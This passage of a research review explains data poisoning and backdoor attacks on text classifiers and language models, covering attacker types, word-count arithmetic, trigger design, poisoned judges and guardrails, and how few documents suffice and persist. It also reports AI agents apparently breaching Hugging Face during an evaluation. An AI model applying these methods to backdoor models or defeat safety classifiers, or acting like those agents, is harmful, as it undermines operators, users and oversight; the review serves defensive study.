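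Their setup also favoured the attacker. They assumed that nobody checked the labels, that the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, and that the developer reused the same prompts in both stages. Having one person do both jobs was a realistic assumption at the time, because Anthropic had collected its data with one annotator per prompt. Rando and Tramèr point out that splitting the jobs would make the process more robust.

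The 0.5% result is more relevant to text classifiers. A reward model is itself a text classifier, since it reads a text and scores it, and an ordinary phishing or toxicity classifier has no second training stage to weaken the attack.

Later studies looked for more effective ways to choose the false labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises one attack, RankPoison, in which reversed preferences made a model's answers noticeably longer while its other behaviour changed little. *SAFER* (2025) used a reward model's internal features to select the most safety-relevant examples and reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels. The model became much worse at judging safety but could still judge ordinary chat. Selecting examples this way requires access to the whole dataset, so the result applies better to an insider than to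 a single annotator.

### Publishers of datasets and pretrained models

Someone who publishes a model or dataset on a public hub such as Hugging Face controls everything in the files, but has to persuade others to download them. Hershkovitz describes attackers who imitate the name of a trusted model, and warns that a compromised data broker could pass the same faulty dataset to many customers. A commercial seller is easier to trace than a hub account because the buyer has a contract with a named company. But the seller may have obtained the data from web pages and annotators unknown to the buyer.

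Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a backdoor in a downloaded model can survive when an organisation fine-tunes the model on its own data. They poisoned versions of the encoder BERT, using a training method meant to keep later fine-tuning from undoing the attack, and then fine-tuned them on clean data, as an organisation would. The triggers were rare strings of letters, which the organisation's data would seldom contain, so fine-tuning would hardly affect them.

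For sentiment, the trigger made the finished classifier label every negative film review as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. The attack on a toxicity classifier also succeeded every time. On spam, it worked only 58% of the time when it had to preserve the classifier's normal performance. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a trigger cannot easily outweigh the obvious signs of spam, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

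In these tests the attacker had the buyer's fine-tuning dataset, which is realistic only if the buyer uses public data. Kurita and colleagues repeated the tests with an attacker who had only a different dataset for the same kind of task. The backdoors for sentiment and toxicity still worked almost every time, but the spam classifier's score on ordinary email fell from 99 to about 69 out of 100, which a buyer would probably notice. When the buyer's training settings made each update change the weights by more than usual, the attack's success rate on sentiment fell from 100% to 65%, and ordinary accuracy also fell somewhat.

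Triggers can be ordinary names. Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies, so anyone who wrote about one of those companies would supply a trigger. The poisoned classifier labelled every negative sentence containing one of the names as positive.

This work is old and used a small model, but *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) extends it to larger models, including LLaMA-7B, and to fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of weights to save money. These methods leave most of the downloaded model unchanged, so they probably give the buyer less chance of overwriting a backdoor. Before the buyer's fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

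Checking a file's hash doesn't protect a buyer from a dishonest publisher, and a file's popularity isn't reliable evidence that it is safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI release became one of the top trending entries on Hugging Face, with over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The security firm that found it thought the count was almost certainly inflated.

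In November 2026 the firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The same outlet's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled 13 malicious repositories the day they appeared, although one of the models had drawn no warning.

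All three cases involved harmful software or rigged instructions packaged with a model, and none involved poisoned training data. They show that strangers can upload malicious files to a major hub and get people to download them. Scans for this kind of code are unlikely to find a backdoor that a classifier has learned, because the backdoor consists only of numbers in the weights.

No published survey appears to measure how many organisations check what they buy or download. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the United States and Britain said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning. Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. The figure does not show how many organisations make checks, and it is weak evidence of how common poisoning is because it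 relies on the managers' own accounts, and some may have counted prompt injection or other attacks as poisoning.

### Employees and intruders with write access

Someone who can edit the training data directly can add examples, change labels or remove the examples that would correct a false one, without having to get past a crawler, a voting system or a second annotator. Hershkovitz notes that an attacker can also tamper with the scripts that clean and convert the data, so that the poison enters after the first checks. The usual protections are to limit who has access, require a second person to approve changes and log every edit.

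Poisoning was more effective with direct access to the training set in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. When they inserted false question-and-answer pairs themselves, with the same 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. The user who could only prompt and vote got the model to choose the falsehood in at most 65% of multiple-choice questions and had no effect on its open-ended answers. Karlsen and Eilertsen's attack on security alerts also assumed direct access, since they wrote both the alerts and the false labels.

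An employee is the easiest attacker to identify if the organisation logs changes and restricts who can edit the logs. An intruder who steals an employee's credentials has the same access, but the log records the changes under that employee's name. Hershkovitz expects a similar problem with AI agents that are allowed to collect and sort internal data, because anyone who takes control of such an agent gains its access.

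In July 2026, the major data hub Hugging Face disclosed that an attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on its servers, steal credentials and access some internal datasets, as Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports. OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation. At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets, but was still investigating. If the attacker had been able to alter them, people who downloaded popular files from the official source could have received poisoned versions.

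### How the actors compare

The table below ranks the actors by how precisely they can influence one chosen classifier, from most to least precise. The ratings are judgements, and several would be different for a careless or unusually strict operator.

| Actor | Access | Cost to the attacker | Traceability | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with write access | Any example or label | Low in money; risks job and prosecution | High if edits are logged | Very high |
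| Intruder with stolen credentials | Same as the employee, until discovered | High; requires a break-in | Low; logs point to the wrong person | Very high |
| Publisher of a pretrained model | The whole model before the buyer fine-tunes it | Moderate; requires skill and a model people want | Low to medium | High if the buyer's task is predictable |
| Publisher or seller of a dataset | Every text and label in it | Moderate; has to attract buyers | Low on a hub, high under contract | High if the buyer's task is predictable |
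| Paid annotator | Labels on assigned texts | Low alone; higher if several people label each text | Medium to high | Medium |
| User who reports or rates | Labels on messages or answers they receive | Low per account; higher for aged accounts | Low to medium | Medium |
| Wikipedia editor | Article text, until someone reverts it | Low | Medium; edits are public but names may be false | Low |
| Website owner or buyer of a lapsed domain | All text at their own addresses | Low | Medium; registration and payment records | Low, unless a dataset lists the address |
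| Commenter on other people's sites | Part of a page, subject to moderation | Low per comment; high for a large campaign | Low | Very low |

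## How does poisoned text make a model misclassify chosen inputs?

A text classifier learns which features tend to occur with each label. An attacker can add examples to the training data that change how one feature affects the predicted label while barely changing the effects of the others. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, because it does little more than count words.

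### A word-counting filter

Suppose an operator trains a naive Bayes filter on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages (the numbers are invented). The word "voucher" occurs in 60 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The filter estimates how likely the word is in each kind of message. It adds one to each count and two to each total so that no estimate is ever zero, an adjustment known as add-one smoothing:

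P(voucher | spam) = (60 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.061

P(voucher | legitimate) = (10 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.011

Dividing the first by the second gives about 5.5, so the word favours spam by 5.5 to 1. An attacker then gets 100 more messages into the training data, each containing "voucher" and labelled "legitimate". The filter now has 1,100 legitimate messages, and 110 of them contain the word:

P(voucher | legitimate) = (110 + 1) / (1,100 + 2) ≈ 0.101

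The estimate for spam is still 0.061, so the ratio falls to about 0.6 to 1, and the word is now mild evidence that a message is legitimate.

To score a whole message, the filter multiplies the ratios of its words together:

odds of spam = (spam messages / legitimate messages) × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

A message without "voucher" gets almost the same score as before. As long as the poisoned messages otherwise resemble ordinary legitimate mail, every other word keeps roughly its old ratio. Only the first term changes, from 1,000/1,000 to 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, so a message that the clean filter scored at 3 to 1 in favour of spam now scores 2.7 to 1 and keeps the same label. Some versions of naive Bayes also treat the absence of a word as evidence, which cancels nearly all of the shift.

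However, the poison removes only one piece of evidence, so the filter can still catch a message whose other words strongly favour spam. For example, if a message contains "voucher" and its other words favour spam by 20 to 1, the clean filter scores it at about 110 to 1 and the poisoned filter at about 11 to 1, which is still clearly spam.

A nonsense word that no genuine message contains would work much better. The clean filter has no data on such a word, so the word's ratio starts at 1 to 1. After 100 poisoned messages, the ratio favours "legitimate" by about 92 to 1, and the filter classifies the same message as legitimate at odds of about 5 to 1. The ratio for "voucher" is harder to change because 60 genuine spam messages counteract the false labels. Researchers often use rare strings as triggers partly for this reason.

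The calculation also shows how an attack can become easier to detect. If the attacker had relabelled 100 real spam messages, the other typical spam words in them would also have started to look legitimate, and the filter would have missed more spam of every kind. Something similar may have happened in Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment with security alerts, where poisoning also lowered overall accuracy. Every poisoned alert described malicious activity, so it linked the label "benign" to that activity as well as to Alice's name, and the dataset had only 150 correctly labelled malicious alerts to offset this. The experiment did not test this explanation.

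### Why neural networks learn a meaningless feature

A neural network keeps no table of word counts. Its weights combine words into more abstract features, and training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the average error. With n clean examples and m poisoned ones, training looks for the weights θ that minimise:

[ Σ L(f_θ(x), y) over clean examples + Σ L(f_θ(x′), y′) over poisoned examples ] / (n + m)

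Here f_θ(x) is the model's output for a text x, y is the label in the dataset, and L is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. The attacker supplies the text x′ and its label y′. The training program treats examples in both sums the same way, so it fits the model to false labels just as it does to true ones.

The attacker wants the resulting model to meet two conditions:

f_θ(x) = the attacker's label, for every targeted input x

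f_θ(x) = what a cleanly trained model would output, for every other input

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) gives nearly the same two conditions for fine-tuned language models, with an attacker who supplies a small part of the training data but does not control how training runs. Real attacks meet the two conditions only approximately, so researchers report an attack success rate and a clean accuracy.

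Minimising average error can train a model to classify clean inputs accurately and still give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. Suppose a dataset has 9,900 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, and the model already gets 95% of the clean examples right. It makes 495 errors on those and, if it ignores the trigger, another 100 on the poisoned examples. Learning the rule "if the trigger is present, give the attacker's label" would remove about a sixth of all its errors, and would add none if no clean example contains the trigger.

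In a simple model with one weight per word, each training example adjusts only the weights of the words it contains. Thousands of examples push the weight of a common word up and down, but only the poisoned examples affect the weight of a nonsense word, and they all push it the same way. It doesn't matter that the word is meaningless, because training rewards prediction and includes no separate check of whether a feature makes sense.

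A model also needs spare capacity to hold the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) describes learning a backdoor as learning two classifiers in one, and defines a model's memorisation capacity as the number of irrelevant groups of inputs it can memorise on top of the correct classification. The paper proves that a backdoor attack requires some of this capacity and that, under its assumptions, having some is enough for an attack to exist. A capacity of k allows k separate backdoors at once. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also treats the backdoor as a second task, and the trigger switches the model from its main task to that one. Modern language models have a great deal of spare capacity, so this requirement offers operators little protection.

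Experiments on images suggest that a network can learn a spurious pattern from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a meaningless pattern to a few training images of one class and kept the correct labels. With one to three such images among 50,000 or more, the networks began to associate the pattern with the class, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. On the datasets with ten classes, the researchers counted an association when the pattern raised the predicted probability of the class by more than ten percentage points. An increase of that size is often too small to change the predicted label, so the result doesn't mean that three examples make a dependable backdoor.

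Yang and colleagues also describe an accidental case. A set of training photographs included one of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier became more likely to label anyone in front of a pink background as Tony Blair.

Theory suggests that neural networks are easier to backdoor than simpler models. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be for a given poisoning rate, counted in examples of the class under attack. If π is that rate and α is the trigger's strength, then:

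linear model: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

model that learns its own features: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the attacker can place only a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong to make the linear model misclassify inputs, but only about three times as strong for the feature-learning model. The trigger affects a linear model only by shifting the average of the poisoned examples, whereas a feature-learning model can learn to detect the trigger itself. In both cases, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to the square of π, so it is very small when π is small.

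Seddik and Seddik proved this for a single artificial neuron and idealised data, and found the same pattern in networks trained on synthetic data and small images. They did not test text, where a trigger's "strength" has no exact equivalent. The closest equivalent might be how rarely the trigger's wording occurs in ordinary messages.

### Triggers made of a theme

A fixed string of odd letters is easy to search for once somebody suspects it. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) used a less obvious trigger, the theme of a review. They built a text generator to rewrite positive reviews so that they suggested either Asian food or a waitress but stayed positive. They then labelled the rewritten reviews "negative" and trained three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on the result. The encoders learned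 to associate the theme with the false label, even though the wording differed from one review to the next.

In the paper's main result, poisoning about 1% of the examples made BERT give the attacker's label to more than 80% of triggered inputs, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to normal. It is unclear whether the 1% refers to the whole dataset or only to the class from which the poison came.

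Chan and colleagues report exact figures for higher poisoning rates on a harder task, in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With 5% of examples poisoned, BERT wrongly answered "follows" for 98.7% of triggered pairs in one dataset, compared with 0.03% for an unpoisoned BERT. When the target was "contradicts", the poisoned model gave that answer 99.3% of the time, but the unpoisoned one did so 54.5% of the time. The rewriting had evidently made many sentences look like contradictions, so more than half of the apparent success was not due to poisoning.

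Human readers would have had a fair chance of noticing the poisoned reviews. A panel of five judged 96% of the original reviews natural, but only 61% of those rewritten around a waitress and 29% of those rewritten around Asian food. The panel also judged nearly all of the rewritten reviews positive, so their "negative" labels were visibly wrong.

The test reviews came from the same generator as the poison, so the experiment shows that an attacker with the generator could trigger the backdoor. It does not show that a customer's own review of a Thai restaurant would trigger it. That would be more worrying, because it would build discrimination into the classifier without further action by the attacker.

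More recent attacks use other features that are hard to search for. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) lists language-model backdoors that respond to a type of situation or a concept, and others that affect a whole task. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* uses an emotional writing style as its trigger. The attacker has no access to the finished model's inputs, so the backdoor would depend on users who happen to write in that style.

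### Poison that never mentions the trigger

Poisoned training data can make a classifier mishandle a phrase without containing that phrase, so an operator who searches the data for it might find nothing. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They trained RoBERTa to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and wanted it to label any negative sentence about "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. They added 50 poisoned examples, less than 0.1% of the total, to a training set of 67,439.

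When the poisoned examples contained the film's title, the attack succeeded on all 100 negative test sentences that mentioned it. When the poisoned examples shared no word or word fragment with the title, it still succeeded on 49%. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at most.

This attack would not work on the word-counting filter. If the 100 extra legitimate messages had not contained "voucher", the word would have become slightly rarer in legitimate mail, and its ratio would have risen from 5.5 to 6.1. The attack works on a neural network because many words share the same weights, so training on one text alters the model's response to others. Wallace and colleagues searched for texts that would change the weights much as sentences containing the title would.

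The researchers could only partly explain why the resulting examples worked. One theory was that the model represented these examples internally as if they were sentences about the film. Some did end up close to such sentences after training, but many started out further from them than ordinary training examples did, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

The concealed attack is weaker than the plain one and requires more knowledge to prepare. Wallace and colleagues did not use the weights of the model they attacked, but they prepared the poison with models of the same design. They acknowledge that attacking a real system would require some knowledge of its dataset and architecture. The poisoned texts often read as broken English, which a reviewer might notice even without knowing the trigger.

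In both versions, people uninvolved in the attack would set off the trigger, as with the company names that Kurita and colleagues used. A company that uses public posts to measure opinion of its products could get false results even if the attacker wrote none of those posts.

### How poison spreads from one task to another

All of these attacks affect the task whose data the attacker poisoned. Many operators now use one general language model for several tasks, usually after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many different tasks, each with a written instruction. Instruction tuning is meant to help a model follow instructions it has not seen before. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, asked whether it also causes poisoned data to affect tasks whose data the attacker did not poison.

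The researchers trained versions of the T5 language model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half of them about sentiment and half about toxic language. They poisoned five of the datasets, using "James Bond" as the trigger. They tested the models on thirteen tasks that were not used in training, including product reviews, hate speech and personal attacks. Each test text was negative or harmful and contained the trigger.

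With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, the model wrongly gave the favourable label to 92.8% of these texts. The favourable label varied by task, such as "positive" in one and "not toxic" in another. The model had apparently learned that the phrase signalled something good in general, and applied this to each new set of labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

The attack also worked with correct labels, though less well. When all 100 poisoned examples were positive texts labelled as positive, the misclassification rate was 55.6%, and it rose to 77.6% with 400 examples. Such clean-label poison would still work even if the operator had its own staff relabel the submitted texts.

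The phrase's original meaning did little to prevent the attack. Wan and colleagues could make the model treat even "this talentless actor" as favourable, despite what it had learned about those words in pretraining. They could also make it treat "James Bond" as unfavourable, with a misclassification rate of 81%.

Their method supports the comparison with word counting. They chose the poisoned examples by reasoning about a simple model that gives each word or short phrase a weight, which approximated a language model with billions of weights well enough. Careful selection mattered most for extending the attack to dissimilar tasks. In one comparison, randomly picked false-label examples caused errors on 83.8% of sentiment texts, more than the selected examples did, but on only 37.7% of toxicity texts, compared with 70.7% for the selected ones.

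A second experiment showed that the same amount of poison does more damage when it is spread across more tasks. Wan and colleagues trained a model on 756 tasks, aiming to make it fail at any task whenever the input contained the trigger. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many tasks contained them. With all the poison in two tasks, the trigger reduced scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop without poisoning. With the poison in 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. This is probably because a model can treat a pattern in two tasks as specific to those tasks, but a general rule fits the data better when the pattern appears in many.

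An attacker who can reach only one of a model's many training datasets may therefore be able to affect only tasks similar to those in that dataset. Open collections that accept contributions to many tasks are more exposed. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes another attack on such collections that changes the instruction, for instance by rewriting it in a biblical style, but not the answer.

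The evidence on model size is mixed. In the first experiment, a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. In the second, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest, with 11 billion weights, lost 25.0. All of these models are far smaller than today's much larger models, so the experiments don't show how many examples those would need.

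Models also seem to learn the general task before the poisoned exception. In the first experiment, ordinary accuracy was within 4.5 percentage points of its final level after two passes through the training data, but the poison caused errors on only 21.4% of triggered texts, compared with 92.8% after ten passes. This is consistent with the model first learning the features that explain most of the data and then reducing its remaining errors.

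### Language models as judges and guardrails

Developers increasingly use one language model to evaluate another's output. A "judge" scores answers or picks the better of two, and a "guardrail" labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Both are text classifiers, and developers often make them by fine-tuning an open model on scored or labeled examples.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, poisoned a judge based on the open model Mistral 7B, which scored answers from 1 to 5. They imagined a developer who wants its own chatbot to win a comparison and has trained the chatbot to include a trigger in every answer. They poisoned 10% of the judge's training examples and varied how much the attacker controlled. Using a rare word as the trigger, they measured how often the judge gave the chatbot the top score on 80 test questions:

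| Attacker's control over the training data | Realistic example | Top scores before poisoning | Top scores after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes texts, but cannot set labels or choose which texts the developer uses | Owner of a web page | 0% | 1.25% |
| Writes texts and sets their labels | Dishonest annotator | 0% | 25% |
| Also chooses which examples to poison | Insider, or publisher of a ready-made judge | 0% | 93.8% |

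The 1.25% is one answer out of 80. An attacker who could not set labels raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3, but almost never got the top mark. Tong and colleagues conclude that the threat grows with access, which was clearly true for this trigger but not for every trigger. When the trigger was a style of writing, the annotator achieved 85% and the attacker with full control only 62.5%.

The judge was also unreliable before any poisoning, when its scores matched those of the larger model GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time. After poisoning, agreement ranged from about 24% to 55% for the attacks that favoured the chatbot. So the experiment shows that poisoning can control a judge's scores, but it is weak evidence that the judge would otherwise behave normally.

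The guardrail experiment is closer to the classifiers used in security and moderation. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples for a small guardrail model from the Llama family. The model then labelled unsafe prompts containing the trigger as safe 82.9% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 89%), while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%. The unpoisoned model labelled 45% of the same unsafe prompts as safe, so the poisoning added about 38 percentage points. The effect was larger for a model that ranks search results. With 10% of the passages poisoned, it put a document containing the trigger first in 96.9% of searches, compared with 0.7% for a clean document.

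*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes models that label a harmful prompt as safe when the trigger is present. It also includes models that stop refusing harmful requests or change the sentiment of their answers.

### Which assumptions hold outside the laboratory?

Most of these experiments assume an attacker who can set the labels, such as an annotator, an insider or a user who reports spam. An attacker who can only post text on the web would have to rely on correctly labelled poison, which both Wan and colleagues and Tong and colleagues found much less effective. The success rates above 80% therefore apply mainly to attackers who can label an organisation's training data.

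The researchers also put their poisoned examples straight into the training set. A real attacker who submits examples as a contributor may lose some to filters, deduplication or a second annotator's vote. These checks would remove fluent text with a plausible label least often. They would probably remove more of Wallace and colleagues' concealed examples and Chan and colleagues' rewritten reviews, because many of them read unnaturally.

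None of the three attacks from 2020 to 2023 required the weights of the victim's model. Wan and colleagues used a substitute model of their own, but randomly chosen examples, which require no substitute, also did well on sentiment tasks. An attacker can often guess the victim model's design too, because many operators fine-tune the same few public encoders.

Knowledge of the data is harder to get. Chan and colleagues trained their generator on the victim's own dataset, which an attacker can do if the operator uses a public collection of reviews but not if it uses a bank's private emails. Access to the data matters most for subtler attacks. An attacker who only wants to attach a false label to a rare phrase needs to know little more than what the classifier is for.

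How often the trigger occurs in genuine training data may matter more than any of this. The James Bond film came out years after the review dataset that Wallace and colleagues used was released, so no clean example could have mentioned its title and contradicted the poison. A large bank's name, however, might appear in thousands of correctly labelled phishing emails. The "voucher" calculation suggests that 100 false examples would then have much less effect, because the genuine ones would counteract the false association. Small firms, little-known people and newly invented phrases should be easier targets for the same reason.

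The test inputs were also more uniform than real messages. Wallace et al. and Wan et al. inserted the trigger into existing sentences, usually in place of another name or noun. This imitates a phisher adding a phrase to an email fairly well, but it is less certain to show how a poisoned model would treat the varied ways people mention a company or a politician. An attacker who relies on other people's writing would probably succeed less often than these experiments report.

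## How much poisoned text is needed, and does its effect last?

Researchers used to measure the poisoned text an attacker needs as a share of the training data. If success depends on that share, larger datasets are safer because the attacker must add more text to reach it. For a language model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 11 billion tokens, far more than an attacker could place in a few thousand comments or Wikipedia edits.

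Souly and colleagues argue that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the training data contains. Their experiments support this for simple backdoors in models of moderate size. Evidence is mixed on whether the effect lasts through the rest of a model's training.

### The same 250 documents in small and large datasets

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using limited computing power well, so the largest read 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They trained each combination of model size and amount of text three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

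The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. To detect it, they measured perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(token) ]

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each token in turn. A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1%. Souly and colleagues counted text as noticeably garbled if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and they tried no numbers in between.

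The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have had to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights from the public Pythia family and continued its training, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and hardly at all on the amount of clean text in between. However, poison was less effective when it was packed densely into a few training steps. The researchers suggest that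 a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour.

None of these experiments tested models with more than 13 billion weights, a complete production pipeline, or targeted misclassification learned in pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result concerns gibberish output and does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model a complex harmful behaviour.

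When a model is prompted to classify messages, gibberish is also easier to detect than a wrong label chosen by the attacker, because the operator's software can detect an answer that is neither "phishing" nor "legitimate". The attacker benefits from gibberish only if the software delivers messages that it could not classify.

### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

Larger models learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the extra clean text. The word-counting spam filter described earlier points to another possible reason. With 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, 100 poisoned messages made a nonsense word favour "legitimate" by about 92 to 1. With 100,000 genuine messages of each kind, the same 100 poisoned messages give:

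[(100 + 1) / 100,102] / [(0 + 1) / 100,002] ≈ 101 to 1

The hundredfold increase in clean data does nothing to weaken the false association, because none of the new messages contains the word. The result is very different for "voucher", which occurs in 6% of genuine spam and 1% of legitimate mail. In the small dataset, the poison changed the word's ratio from 5.5 to 1 in favour of spam to 0.6 to 1. In the large one, the ratio only falls from 6.0 to:

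[(6,000 + 1) / 100,002] / [(1,100 + 1) / 100,102] ≈ 5.5 to 1

In this simple filter, the poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned examples if genuine data never contains the word, but on their share of the examples containing the word if it is common. Neural networks are more complicated, but Souly and colleagues used triggers that clean text would almost never contain, so their results are weak evidence about an attack that uses the name of a large bank.

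### How many examples does fine-tuning take?

Fine-tuning is closer to how operators build classifiers, and here too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

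attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach 80% success, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so this one only summarizes their data.

The extra clean data in the experiment consisted of harmless instructions. The training data also included harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, but their number always matched the number of poisoned requests. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data gives little protection, but it did not test whether a large amount of closely related clean data would give more.

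The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%. But in the smallest dataset, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model's weights.

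Later work supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples but gives very different figures. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B with a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed, so two runs with the same data could end differently.

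The share of poisoned examples still mattered in one respect, because the clean examples taught the model to call the tool only when the trigger was present. An attacker who added more poisoned data than there was clean data risked a model that misbehaved with or without the trigger, which its operator would notice.

By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports more than 90% success with 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and with 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. The reported percentages imply that all the runs on the smaller model used a dataset of about 550 examples, so those runs cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. Together, these experiments suggest that an operator cannot rely on a large dataset for protection, but they do not establish a safe number of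 poisoned examples for every classifier.

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

After pretraining, a developer fine-tunes the model on example answers and human preferences before releasing it. This stage, called post-training, changes the weights again and may weaken or remove a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly. In one test, they poisoned five of Pythia's roughly 143,000 training batches, near the end of training. The attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and the remaining clean training did not remove the backdoor. Backdoors that all started with nearly 100% success faded at different rates, depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

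Fine-tuning removed much more of the effect. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. Souly and colleagues also trained models directly against the language-switching backdoor, using examples of German questions answered in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, training on a set of 2,000 brought it close to zero.

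With this last method, the researchers had an advantage over a real operator because they knew what the backdoor did. General safety training might happen to counter an attack that makes a model answer harmful requests, but it is much less likely to include examples that correct a false label on emails about a particular parking review. Souly and colleagues also note earlier work in which backdoors introduced by fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in larger models.

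Backdoors from pretraining can survive too. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and then post-trained the models on clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger.
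- A second trigger made models repeat private text from their instructions, and in models with more than a billion weights it extracted more than a handwritten attack did on clean models.
- Poison that favoured one product or false fact over another shifted the models' preferences without any trigger.

The fourth attack, which aimed to make models answer harmful requests, did not measurably increase unsafe answers. The trigger often made the answers incoherent instead. Safety training may have overwritten the intended behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models were too weak to learn it properly.

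The researchers then reduced the amount of poisoned text in the gibberish attack. The attack clearly survived post-training when 0.001% of the training tokens (one million) were poisoned, but not when a tenth as many were. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so this result cannot show whether the attack's survival depends on the share of poisoned tokens or their number.

### A harder behaviour needed far more poison

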